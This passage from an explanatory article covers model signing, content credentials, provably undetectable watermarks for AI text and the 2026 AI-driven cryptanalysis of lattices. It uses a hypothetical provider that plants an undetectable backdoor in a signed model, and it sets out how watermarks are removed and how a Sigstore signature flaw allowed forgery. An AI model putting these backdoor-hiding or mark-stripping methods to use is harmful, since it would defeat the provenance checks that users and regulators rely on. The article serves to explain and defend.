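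| Public log | Certificate Transparency | Usually none | Sigstore's log |
| Who usually checks | The browser | The operating system | The user, by hand |

A long-lived signing key is worth stealing. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, used keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies to sign its drivers, and Windows accepted the drivers as genuine. Sigstore's signers have no long-lived key, so an attacker has to steal the login or the identity token that proves who the signer is, and should then be able to sign only until the token and certificate expire.

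A flaw announced in December 2026 removed that limit. Sigstore accepts Ed25519 signatures, which consist of a point R on an elliptic curve and a number S. A signature is valid if

S × B = R + c × A,

where B is a fixed point, A is the signer's public key and c is a hash of R, A and the message. Sigstore accepted the curve's identity point, which behaves like zero in addition, as a public key. If A is that point, c × A is also zero, whatever the message. Choosing S = 1 and R = B therefore gives a signature that is valid for every message. An attacker with one stolen token could get a certificate for this key and a timestamp for the universal signature, then attach both to new files indefinitely. The security company that found the flaw reported it on 22 November, and Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* says that the maintainers fixed it the same day.

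Tying signatures to identities also requires that no one else can later take over those identities. The software registry npm let maintainers authorize a GitHub repository to publish their package, but it recorded the repository's name instead of its permanent number. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, anyone could register the old name and publish new versions with a valid signed build record. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that GitHub, which owns npm, has since changed the system. A model hub that ties signatures to account names could have the same weakness.

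The idea of a public log comes from web security. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued certificates for google.com and other sites, and someone used them to spy on users in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificates because they carried a trusted authority's real signature. In response, Certificate Transparency introduced public logs to which authorities submit the certificates they issue. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack evidence of logging. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but a site's owner can search them for certificates it never requested. Similarly, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, on PyPI, tells publishers to watch Sigstore's log for their own identity. A publisher that never checks the log could miss an impostor's entry.

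Even with logs, the web still depends on certificate authorities doing their job. In October 2026, a researcher checking a public database found that eight certificates belonging to the Indian authority eMudhra had private keys smaller than 256, one of which was the number 4. Six of the certificates could be used to vouch for any website, and two were for code signing. The keys had been guessable for almost 18 months. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates on the day of the report, but that Mozilla was worried about devices and applications with no reliable way to learn of the revocation. Someone who has already downloaded a model is in a similar position, because no browser maker can block the model for them.

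A signature can also stay valid after the signed software is found to be flawed. In June 2026, Microsoft revoked eleven outdated boot loaders it had signed. An attacker could copy one onto an up-to-date computer and use its flaws to start unsigned software. The certificate behind the signatures expired later that month, but as Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI* (2026) explains, computers ignore the expiry date when they check a boot loader. A signature on an old version of Snoogle's classifier would likewise stay valid after Snoogle had fixed a fault in it. An attacker who controlled the download could serve the old version, so the bank also needs a trustworthy way to learn which version is current.

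### Who signs models and who checks them

By late 2026, several large publishers were signing their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore and tells users which email identity to look for. Google and the hub Kaggle built a prototype that signs a model automatically when someone uploads it, under the uploader's account. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), authors could keep using the same upload tools. However, an intruder who controlled such a hub might be able to sign a replacement model in the author's name, although the log would record this.

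Signature checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual job. The server usually fetches whatever is stored at an address and runs it. Kliukovkin has proposed adding the check to KServe, a widely used system for running models. Hashing a file while it downloads added less than 0.1 per cent to delivery time, while reading it again afterwards added up to 53 per cent. Speed is therefore a poor reason to skip the check. A program on the same machine could still alter the file after the check, so the bank must also protect its servers.

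NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the same catalogue as the model. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace both, and only users who had kept the real certificate from an earlier visit would notice.

Many people run compressed copies of models instead of the files the original publishers signed. Models are often too large for a personal computer, so third parties upload copies in which each weight takes about four bits instead of 16. A signature covers exact bytes, so the publisher's signature doesn't apply to the copy. The person who made the copy can sign it, but their signature would be just as valid on a copy with a backdoor.

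Users could check a compressed copy of a model by compressing the original themselves and comparing hashes. The Debian project does something similar for software, and independent rebuilds reproduce more than 96 per cent of its packages exactly. For models, the result depends on details such as whether the compiled code rounds once or twice when it multiplies and then adds. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, and found that none recorded enough detail to repeat the compression exactly. When the researchers worked out the missing compiler setting and compression recipe for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting gave identical results on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality, so publishers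 could fix much of the problem easily. Exact recomputation still wouldn't catch an attacker who designed the original weights to misbehave only after compression.

### Content credentials for images and video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, applies the same idea to images, video and audio through signed records called content credentials. When a camera or an AI image generator saves a picture, it can add a manifest that names the device or program and gives a hash of the image data. It signs the manifest with a certified key and usually stores it inside the picture file. An editing program can then add its own signed manifest that lists the changes and refers to the earlier one, so a viewer can follow the picture's history.

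If someone alters the picture without changing the manifest, or copies the manifest into another picture, the hash no longer matches. But anyone can remove the manifest, because it is metadata stored beside the pixels. A screenshot, for example, captures only the pixels. Social networks often remove the manifest without meaning to deceive anyone, when they shrink an uploaded photograph and save it as a new file without the metadata. Even if they kept the old manifest, its hash would not match the smaller picture.

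Most pictures have never had content credentials, so a viewer who finds none learns very little. A browser, by contrast, can refuse to trust a website without a certificate because nearly every legitimate site now has one. Content credentials therefore work better for a newspaper that wants to prove where its photograph came from than for a reader who wants to catch a fake. C2PA also allows publishers to keep manifests in an online database and find them again from an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, a summary of the picture that survives resizing. This helps only if the watermark or fingerprint also survives the other edits people make.

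Credentials can also be misleading even when they are correctly signed. In 2025, a photographer found that the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure mode could make the camera sign a picture that another camera had taken. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Even a camera without this flaw will sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake image.

### A valid signature on a backdoored model

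If Snoogle plants its backdoor before it signs the files, all the bank's checks pass, because they show only that Snoogle published these exact bytes and that nobody has changed them since. The XZ backdoor reached Linux distributions in a similar way, through releases that Jia Tan, one of the project's maintainers, had signed.

Web certificates have the same limit. A fraudster can register an address that resembles a bank's and get a valid certificate for it, because the authority checks only that the applicant controls the address. The browser then sets up a secure connection to the fraudster. Help Net Security's *Why SBOMs, signing, and provenance still don't tell you* (2026) likewise notes that a software signature helps establish who published a program but not what it will do.

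Signing does make it easier to hold Snoogle responsible. If an investigator later finds the backdoor, Snoogle cannot easily claim that someone altered the file after publication. Browsers deal with fraudulent sites partly by keeping lists of reported addresses, and model hubs could similarly block the hashes of bad models. But someone has to discover the backdoor first, which Snoogle can make infeasible.

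## Marking a model's output with a secret key

A content credential is attached to a file, so a paragraph copied into an email loses it, and anyone can strip it from a picture. A watermark is a statistical pattern hidden in the output itself, which someone with the right key can detect. Suppose Snoogle also runs a chatbot, and the bank wants to know whether the chatbot wrote the employer's reference attached to a loan application. If Snoogle watermarks its text, it can use its key to check the letter for the watermark.

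The alternative to a watermark is software that looks for habits typical of AI writing. This becomes less reliable as models write more like people. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) point out in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* that such software has led to false accusations against students and misjudges non-native English speakers more often. They designed a watermark that nobody can notice without the key, and its detector almost never flags text written without the key.

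### Replacing the random numbers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program then picks one at random. The scheme is easier to follow if each token is written as a string of bits and the program picks one bit at a time. GPT-4 had 100,277 tokens, so 17 bits per token are enough. To output 1 with probability p, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, then outputs 1 if u is at most p and 0 otherwise.

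One way to mark the text is to secretly divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and make green tokens more likely. Text with unusually many green tokens then probably came from the model. But this changes what the model writes. Christ and colleagues give the example of a model that writes less about bananas because the word is on its red list. KGW, a well-known scheme from 2023, uses the last few tokens to generate new lists at every step, but it still alters the probabilities.

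Christ and colleagues leave p alone and change only where u comes from. For the j-th bit, the program computes

uⱼ = F(k, j),

where F is a pseudorandom function and k is Snoogle's secret key. To anyone without the key, the bits look as random as before. Snoogle can recompute every u and give each bit of a suspect text a score, which is ln(1/u) if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. Suppose p is ½ every time:

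| u | Marked text | Score | Someone else's text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1.61 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Average | | 1.48 | | 0.87 |

In someone else's text, the bits are independent of u, and the score averages 1 over a long text. In marked text, the denominator inside the logarithm, u or 1 − u, is never above ½. This halves its range, which raises the average score by ln 2, to about 1.69.

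Over 400 bits, unmarked text scores about 400 and marked text about 677. Both scores have a standard deviation of 20, so they are very unlikely to overlap. If Snoogle flagged every text that scored above 540, it would wrongly flag fewer than one unmarked text in 400 million, and it would miss marked texts even more rarely. The calculation requires only the text and the key, so Snoogle doesn't need to know what prompt produced the letter.

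### Making every response different

With this formula, each bit position would use the same u in every response, so a user who repeated a question would get the same answer every time and might guess why. Christ and colleagues therefore begin each response with truly random numbers. The program keeps a running total of log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave to each chosen bit. This total, the text's empirical entropy, measures how much random choice went into the text.

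Once the total reaches a set level, such as 128 bits, the program saves the text so far as the opening, r, and computes F(k, r, j) from then on. The chance that a new response has the same opening as a given earlier one is at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so each response gets fresh numbers. Snoogle doesn't know where the opening of a suspect text ended, so it tries every possible place. With 400 places to try and the threshold of 540, it would still wrongly flag fewer than one text in a million. A second version of the scheme uses each stretch of text as the opening for the next one, which lets Snoogle detect a long enough excerpt.

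Another distinguishing game defines undetectability. The player can send any prompts to the original model and to a second model, and must guess whether the second is marked. If F were a truly random function, the marked model's responses would have the same probabilities as the original's unless an opening repeated. Telling the models apart would therefore require breaking the pseudorandom function, so the proof only has to assume that one-way functions exist.

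Undetectability also guarantees that the watermark does not make the text noticeably worse. If marked essays failed some efficient test of quality more often than unmarked ones, a player could use that test to win the game. The same property hid Snoogle's backdoor from accuracy tests, but here it benefits the chatbot's users.

### Why some text cannot carry a mark

If a user asks the chatbot to repeat a sentence exactly, there is only one right answer and nowhere to hide a mark. In general, the average score of a marked bit is

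1 + ln 2 × H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p), the entropy of the choice, is 1 when p is ½ and 0 when the outcome is certain. If p is 0.99, H(p) is about 0.08 and the average score is only 1.056. About 61,000 such bits would stand out as clearly as 400 evenly balanced ones.

High average entropy is not enough either. A model that returns an empty response 99 per cent of the time and a huge random string otherwise can have arbitrarily high average entropy, but almost none of its responses can carry a mark. Christ and colleagues therefore guarantee detection only for texts that themselves have enough empirical entropy. They also prove that any scheme that marks predictable text is detectable, because a user can send the same prompt many times and compare how often each answer comes back. The number of queries this takes grows exponentially with the entropy of the answers.

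Their guarantee requires a lot of text. For a text of L bits, the theorem requires at least about 5.8 × λ × √L bits of empirical entropy, where λ is the security level. With λ at 128, the text would need about 550,000 bits even if every bit were evenly balanced. A provider that accepts occasional false alarms can detect much shorter texts, as in the 400-bit example, but a short email may still contain too little entropy.

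### Keeping the mark readable after edits

Changing one word in the opening changes r, so F gives numbers unrelated to the rest of the text and the score drops to that of unmarked text. The second version still works after such an edit as long as two consecutive stretches remain intact, but paraphrasing or translation can remove the mark.

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, proposed a more robust tool called a pseudorandom code. Its encoded messages, or codewords, look like random bits to anyone without the key, but the key holder can recognise them even after many errors. In an ordinary error-correcting code, redundancy makes the codewords easy for anyone to recognise.

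*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) analyses a way to write such a codeword into text:

1. Snoogle generates a codeword and a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each token in the vocabulary.
2. For each position, the program draws two candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities.
3. If the two candidates have different values, the program picks the one that matches the next bit of the codeword. If they have the same value, it tosses a coin.

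The codeword's bits look like coin tosses, so each of the two candidate tokens is chosen half the time, and tokens appear with the same probabilities as in unmarked text. If the function splits the likely tokens evenly between 0 and 1, the candidates' bits differ half the time and the text matches the codeword in 75 per cent of positions. Replacing a fifth of the tokens with random ones lowers this to 70 per cent.

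The key to Christ and Gunn's main construction is a list of small groups of positions. In each codeword, every group contains an even number of ones. Suppose the groups are triples. In unmarked text, half of them will be even by chance. In text that matches the codeword in 70 per cent of positions, the share is

½ + ½ × (2 × 0.7 − 1)³ = 53.2 per cent.

With 10,000 triples in a text of 20,000 tokens, Snoogle would count about 5,320 even triples, compared with the 5,000 expected by chance, and the standard deviation is 50. Real codes need larger groups, because an outsider with enough codewords could find triples by trying them all. They also flip some of each codeword's bits at random, so that nobody can find the groups with linear algebra. Both precautions weaken the signal, so detecting it requires a longer text.

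The proof that outsiders cannot recognise the codewords assumes that learning parity with noise, which is LWE with single bits in place of large numbers, is hard. One version also assumes that hidden groups of this kind are hard to find. Christ and Gunn designed codes that tolerate deleted bits as well as changed ones, which matters for text because deleting one word shifts all the words after it. Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) write in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* that the early codes did not protect against someone who had studied other marked texts before choosing the edits, and they address this weakness.

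The method also works for pictures. Many image generators start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture. In *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, Gunn, Zhao and Song use a pseudorandom code to choose the starting noise.

### Letting other people check the mark

*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) describes a pseudorandom code as encryption that still decrypts after many errors. Unlike a TLS record, a watermark has to survive small changes because people edit text for ordinary reasons.

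A secret-key watermark resembles a message authentication code (MAC) in that only key holders can check it. If Snoogle tells the bank that Snoogle's chatbot wrote the reference, the bank can't verify the claim without the key.

A MAC also prevents forgery, which the 2023 watermark is not guaranteed to do. The watermark's guarantee against false alarms covers only text written independently of the key, so it doesn't rule out someone copying a marked paragraph and adding false claims around it to make the chatbot look responsible for them. A mark that survives small edits makes forgery easier, because a forger can insert the word "not" to reverse a sentence's meaning without removing the mark.

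Snoogle could publish its key so that anyone could check the mark, but then anyone could also forge it or test whether they had removed it. Digital signatures avoid this by using separate keys for making and checking a signature. In Fairoze, Garg and colleagues' *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), the provider signs an opening passage and chooses the later words so that their hashes encode the signature. Anyone with the public key can read the signature and verify it.

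An ordinary signature becomes invalid if the signed passage changes at all, so later papers try to make signatures that tolerate edits. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) specifies the minimum length of passage that someone must copy, exactly or approximately, for the mark to verify. The mark then verifies no matter what text surrounds the passage, so a reader would still need to know which part the provider's model wrote.

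*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) proves that a combined scheme exists if certain components exist. The provider computes a short summary of a picture, for example, that stays nearly the same under ordinary edits. It signs the summary, then hides the summary and signature in the picture with a conventional watermark. A checker extracts them, verifies the signature and compares the signed summary with a new summary of the picture. This prevents forgery only if nobody can make a different picture with a matching summary. Embedding models are a natural way to produce these summaries, but Bogdanov and colleagues showed that whoever trains the model can plant such matches between different inputs.

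### The argument that every watermark can be removed

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no watermark can withstand a determined attacker, even one with less computing power than the provider and no key. They call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the output much worse. Their proof has two premises:

- **The attacker can judge quality.** Given a prompt and a response, the attacker can tell whether the response is as good as the original. This seems plausible because checking work is usually easier than producing it, and the attacker could even ask the marked model for its opinion.
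- **Good responses are plentiful and connected.** A small random change has a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough such changes lead to what is effectively a random good response.

A usable watermark must rarely cause false alarms, so only a small share of all good responses can count as marked. An attacker who makes many small changes and keeps those that preserve quality eventually reaches a nearly random good response, which is almost certainly unmarked. This response need not mean the same as the original. For example, a student who wants to cheat only needs an essay that would get the same grade. The attack doesn't work when a prompt has only one good answer, but that answer could not carry a watermark anyway.

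Zhang and colleagues tried this on three watermarks for text. The average detection score for KGW fell from 6.2 standard deviations above unmarked text to 1.6, and the scores for the other two fell from 8.2 to 1.5 and from 3.5 to 0.7. GPT-4 rated the results against the originals on a scale from −1 to 1, and the averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, a slight loss of quality. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, expect the premises to become more realistic as models improve, because the models will also become better judges.

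Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both premises in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025). To test the second, they took two responses to the same prompt, changed one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which response the result came from. If the changes had led to a random good response, the models could only have guessed. The models identified the right response in all 4,555 tests, although a few tests needed a stronger model.

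To test the first premise, the researchers compared automatic judges with people's opinions of 795 edited texts. The best judge scored 77.4 per cent on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Such mistakes add up over many edits. Full attacks on three watermarks removed the mark from 26.1 per cent of texts on average. Volunteers compared samples of these texts with the originals and found that many had become worse. The success rate was 10.5 per cent when counting only texts that were still as good as the originals.

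These averages include some very weak attacks, but a real attacker would choose a strong one. After human review, the best attack on each of the three watermarks succeeded 18, 23 and 49 per cent of the time. The most successful attack rewrote single sentences and removed the SIR watermark from 75 per cent of texts before review, even though the models could still match every text to its source. So an attacker doesn't need to reach a random response to remove a watermark, and the tracing test is weak evidence of whether a watermark survives.

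The human review was also small, with ten volunteers and at most 20 texts for each combination of watermark and attack. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that better judges could make the attacks practical, and much stronger models have appeared since 2025. Removal was harder in their experiments than the theorem suggested, but that doesn't refute the theorem. Vaikuntanathan lists whether unremovable watermarks exist as an open problem.

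Christ and colleagues had already proved a more limited impossibility result for undetectable watermarks. If a service lets users specify how a response begins, they can remove any undetectable watermark by requesting the text one token at a time. This takes about one query per token, so it is slow and may be expensive, but it doesn't require a judge of quality.

### Watermarks in use

In 2024, Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text, a watermark for language models. In a test on live Gemini traffic, users rated marked and unmarked responses about equally. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of the same method, in which the key and the few words before it determine the random choice of each word. The approach goes back to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson.

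If the random number depends on only a few preceding words, the detector can read those words directly from the text, and an edit disturbs only the choices just after it. But short phrases recur, and the random number may repeat when they do. Christ and colleagues note that Aaronson's scheme is undetectable only as long as no two responses share a passage of a certain length. Readers are unlikely to notice such repetitions, but this is a weaker guarantee than one that holds for every efficient player.

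By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks on all the company's supported models, although six older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the sampling settings. Only selected organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, can use the detector. A positive result means Claude probably processed the text, possibly by translating or heavily editing something a person wrote. A negative result proves little, because the text may be too short, paraphrased or from another company's model. Anthropic expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite, and gives no error rates.

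### What European law requires

Providers are adopting watermarks partly because Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires them to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026). The rules also cover non-EU companies if people use their systems' output in the EU. Violations can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (Hamit, *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, 2026).

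About 190 companies and organisations, including Google and Anthropic, had signed a voluntary code of practice by the end of July. Signatories can follow the code to show that they comply, while others must show that their own methods are good enough. Some critics worried that the code's preference for watermarks would make AI writing worse. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

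The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "where technically feasible", according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live*, so it doesn't demand a watermark that nobody can remove. The kind of watermark described here is easy to avoid when the model's weights are public. The program that picks the tokens adds the mark, so someone who runs the model on their own computer can use ordinary random numbers instead.

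## The hard problems all of this rests on

Most of the backdoors, proofs, watermarks and encrypted computations described so far rest on the assumption that certain problems are computationally hard. In 2026, AI systems found better ways to attack some of these problems.

| Method | What must stay hard |
|---|---|
| Signature backdoor | Inverting a one-way function (in practice, forging the chosen signature) |
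| Backdoor in random Fourier features | Continuous LWE |
| Backdoors in random ReLU features or in the final layers of trained networks | Sparse PCA |
| Statistically undetectable backdoor | Nothing for hiding it; unstructured lattice problems for the key's advantage |
| Backdoors hidden by obfuscation | Breaking indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Undetectable text watermark | Inverting a one-way function |
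| Watermark based on a pseudorandom code | Learning parity with noise |
| Proofs of training and inference | Attacking a hash function or an elliptic curve |
| Homomorphic encryption | Usually ring-LWE |
| Splitting data into shares | Nothing, if the servers don't collude |
| Signed models and media | Usually elliptic-curve problems or factoring |
| Weight extraction, smoothing, oblivious defence | Nothing |

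The existence of one-way functions is the safest assumption in the table, because any function that is hard to invert satisfies it. If someone broke elliptic curves, Snoogle could build its signatures from a hash function instead. Homomorphic encryption has fewer alternatives, because a server can add and multiply ciphertexts only if they have algebraic structure, which an attacker may also be able to use. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, draws a similar distinction between signatures and proofs, which can rely on hash functions alone, and public-key encryption, which cannot.

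### Equations with small errors

Learning with errors (LWE) starts from ordinary simultaneous equations. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are secret whole numbers, all calculations are modulo 101, and an attacker sees

10s₁ + 7s₂ ≈ 66,
21s₁ + 40s₂ ≈ 60,
58s₁ + 33s₂ ≈ 35,

where each right-hand side is off by at most 1. An attacker who ignores the errors and solves the first two equations gets s₁ = 97 and s₂ = 44. Putting these into the third equation gives 8 instead of 35, so they must be wrong. The secret numbers are 3 and 5, for which the exact right-hand sides are 65, 61 and 36. Elimination multiplies the equations by large numbers, and this magnifies the errors until they swamp the answer.

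A computer can try all 10,201 pairs when there are two unknowns, but with several hundred unknowns, trying every combination would take far too long, and the best known shortcuts are still impractical.

LWE is a lattice problem because the exact right-hand sides for all possible secrets form a regular grid, here in three dimensions, one for each equation. The attacker knows the point (66, 60, 35) and has to find the nearby grid point (65, 61, 36). Encyclopedia.pub distinguishes this search problem from a decision problem, in which the attacker only has to tell LWE equations from ones with random right-hand sides. Encryption needs the decision problem to be hard too, because ciphertexts should look random.

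### Structured and unstructured lattices

In plain LWE, every equation has its own random coefficients, so 768 equations in 768 unknowns have 589,824 of them. Ring-LWE saves work by reusing coefficients. With four unknowns, they might be

5, 2, 8, 1
−1, 5, 2, 8
−8, −1, 5, 2
−2, −8, −1, 5.

Each row is the one above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign reversed. The four numbers in the first row therefore determine all sixteen. A computer can multiply by a block of n rows like this in about n log n steps instead of n². Mathematicians treat the block as a polynomial, and n is its degree.

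Module-LWE arranges several of these blocks in a larger square, with k blocks along each side, where k is called the rank. Ring-LWE is the case where k is 1. ML-KEM, the post-quantum standard that NIST published for key agreement, uses blocks of degree 256 and a rank of 2, 3 or 4. At rank 3, its nine blocks need 2,304 random numbers, while an unstructured matrix of the same size would need 589,824. The savings are much larger for the homomorphic scheme CKKS, where an unstructured matrix with 65,536 rows and columns would have about 4.3 billion entries.

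Lattices with this kind of repetition are called structured. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure. Designers hoped this meant that the structure did not weaken security, but there were already reasons for doubt. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), Craig Gentry's original 2009 homomorphic encryption scheme is vulnerable to a polynomial-time quantum attack if it uses the same kind of polynomials as ML-KEM.

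### What AI systems found in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition. HAWK relies on the difficulty of finding how to transform one lattice into another with the same shape but a different description, rather than on LWE. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, and the person overseeing it was not an expert in lattices.

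The attack reduced the work needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, the smallest version, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024, so both remain impractical to attack. But restoring the original security level would require keys twice as large, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal. The newsletter qtonicquantum says that the designers withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the attack became public, although they had known about it since June.

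Anthropic's model also sped up an attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds instead of ten, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, so it is impractical. The model found the improvement in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Another result improved attacks on Poseidon, a hash function used in many proof systems, by a factor of less than ten.

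In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that a list of short conditions all hold. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* describes the algorithm that OpenAI's model found, which takes more than polynomial but less than exponential time. Anthropic's model reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

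This result also led to new attacks on structured lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives an attack on one case of ring-LWE, in which the secret numbers are all 0 or 1. Its running time is 2 to a power of roughly N/√(log N), where N measures the size of the problem. The divisor √(log N) grows slowly, reaching only 4 when N is 65,536. Smart, who wrote the paper with ChatGPT, finds no practical size at which the attack would beat existing methods.

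### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One gives a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of ring-LWE and module-LWE. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, had begun studying the results two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, ignoring polynomial factors, as

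n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is the degree, k is the rank and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial, which means slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. For example, if n is 1,024, n³ is 2³⁰, n^(log n) is 2¹⁰⁰ and 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

The formula greatly understates the work needed to attack the standards. With n = 256, n^(log n) is only 2⁶⁴, but CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to attack the smallest versions of ML-KEM and its companion signature standard, ML-DSA. The rest of the work comes from the rank and other factors that the formula leaves out. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation that higher ranks require. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach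 higher security levels by increasing the rank while keeping the degree at 256, so they avoid the increases in degree that would help the new algorithm most.

Experts disagree about how much this should worry people. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vaikuntanathan says the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. Aaronson is more concerned that later discoveries will turn the weakness into a usable attack. CIRG also thinks improvements are likely soon, but it doesn't know whether they will make real systems easier to attack.

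The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). The papers strengthen the theory behind these lattices, and Anthropic also reported finding no better attacks on mainstream schemes that use them. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence of their security. A failed attack is more informative when others know how hard the attacker tried, so CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they attempted and how much effort it took.

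Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses elsewhere in the internet's cryptography, which they disclosed on 5 December without naming the affected systems or publishing their methods. They said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Their call for a faster move to those standards suggests that the problem lies in older public-key methods, such as RSA or elliptic curves, but they have not confirmed this.

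### What a break would mean for each method

A practical attack on ring-LWE would do the most damage to encrypted inference. Snoogle could read the loan applications it was supposed to process without reading, including old ones if it had kept the ciphertexts. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports Buterin's view that the new algorithm affects CKKS and a similar scheme, BFV. It does not affect GSW, a homomorphic scheme based on plain LWE, but GSW is very inefficient.

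CIRG's estimate of the computing resources the new algorithm needs covers ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but not CKKS. A typical CKKS system has a degree 256 times as large as ML-KEM's and a lower rank. Both differences favour the algorithm, but the resources it needs also depend on the modulus and the size of the errors, so homomorphic schemes need a separate estimate.

Breaking continuous LWE would help the bank. An auditor could then test whether the random numbers in a random Fourier feature network were ordinary normal samples or Gaussian pancakes, and the proof that nobody can find the backdoor would no longer apply. The auditor might also recover Snoogle's secret direction. Anthropic's quantum algorithm doesn't break continuous LWE, because its security rests on problems about arbitrary lattices, not just structured ones. The 2026 lattice results have been slightly unhelpful to defenders, since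 they lowered confidence in the lattices that protect private data and raised confidence in the lattices that can hide backdoors.

Progress on a different problem would expose backdoors that rely on sparse PCA. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes partly from the planted clique conjecture, which only rules out polynomial-time algorithms. An ordinary computer can already find a planted clique in quasi-polynomial time by checking every sufficiently small group of points. This takes far too long for large networks, but a moderately better algorithm might expose backdoors in smaller ones.

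A statistically undetectable backdoor would stay hidden even if someone solved every lattice problem, since honest models contain colliding inputs too. But Snoogle would lose its advantage, because outsiders could also find inputs that nearly collide. For the same reason, an honest trainer could no longer use its secret to prove authorship.

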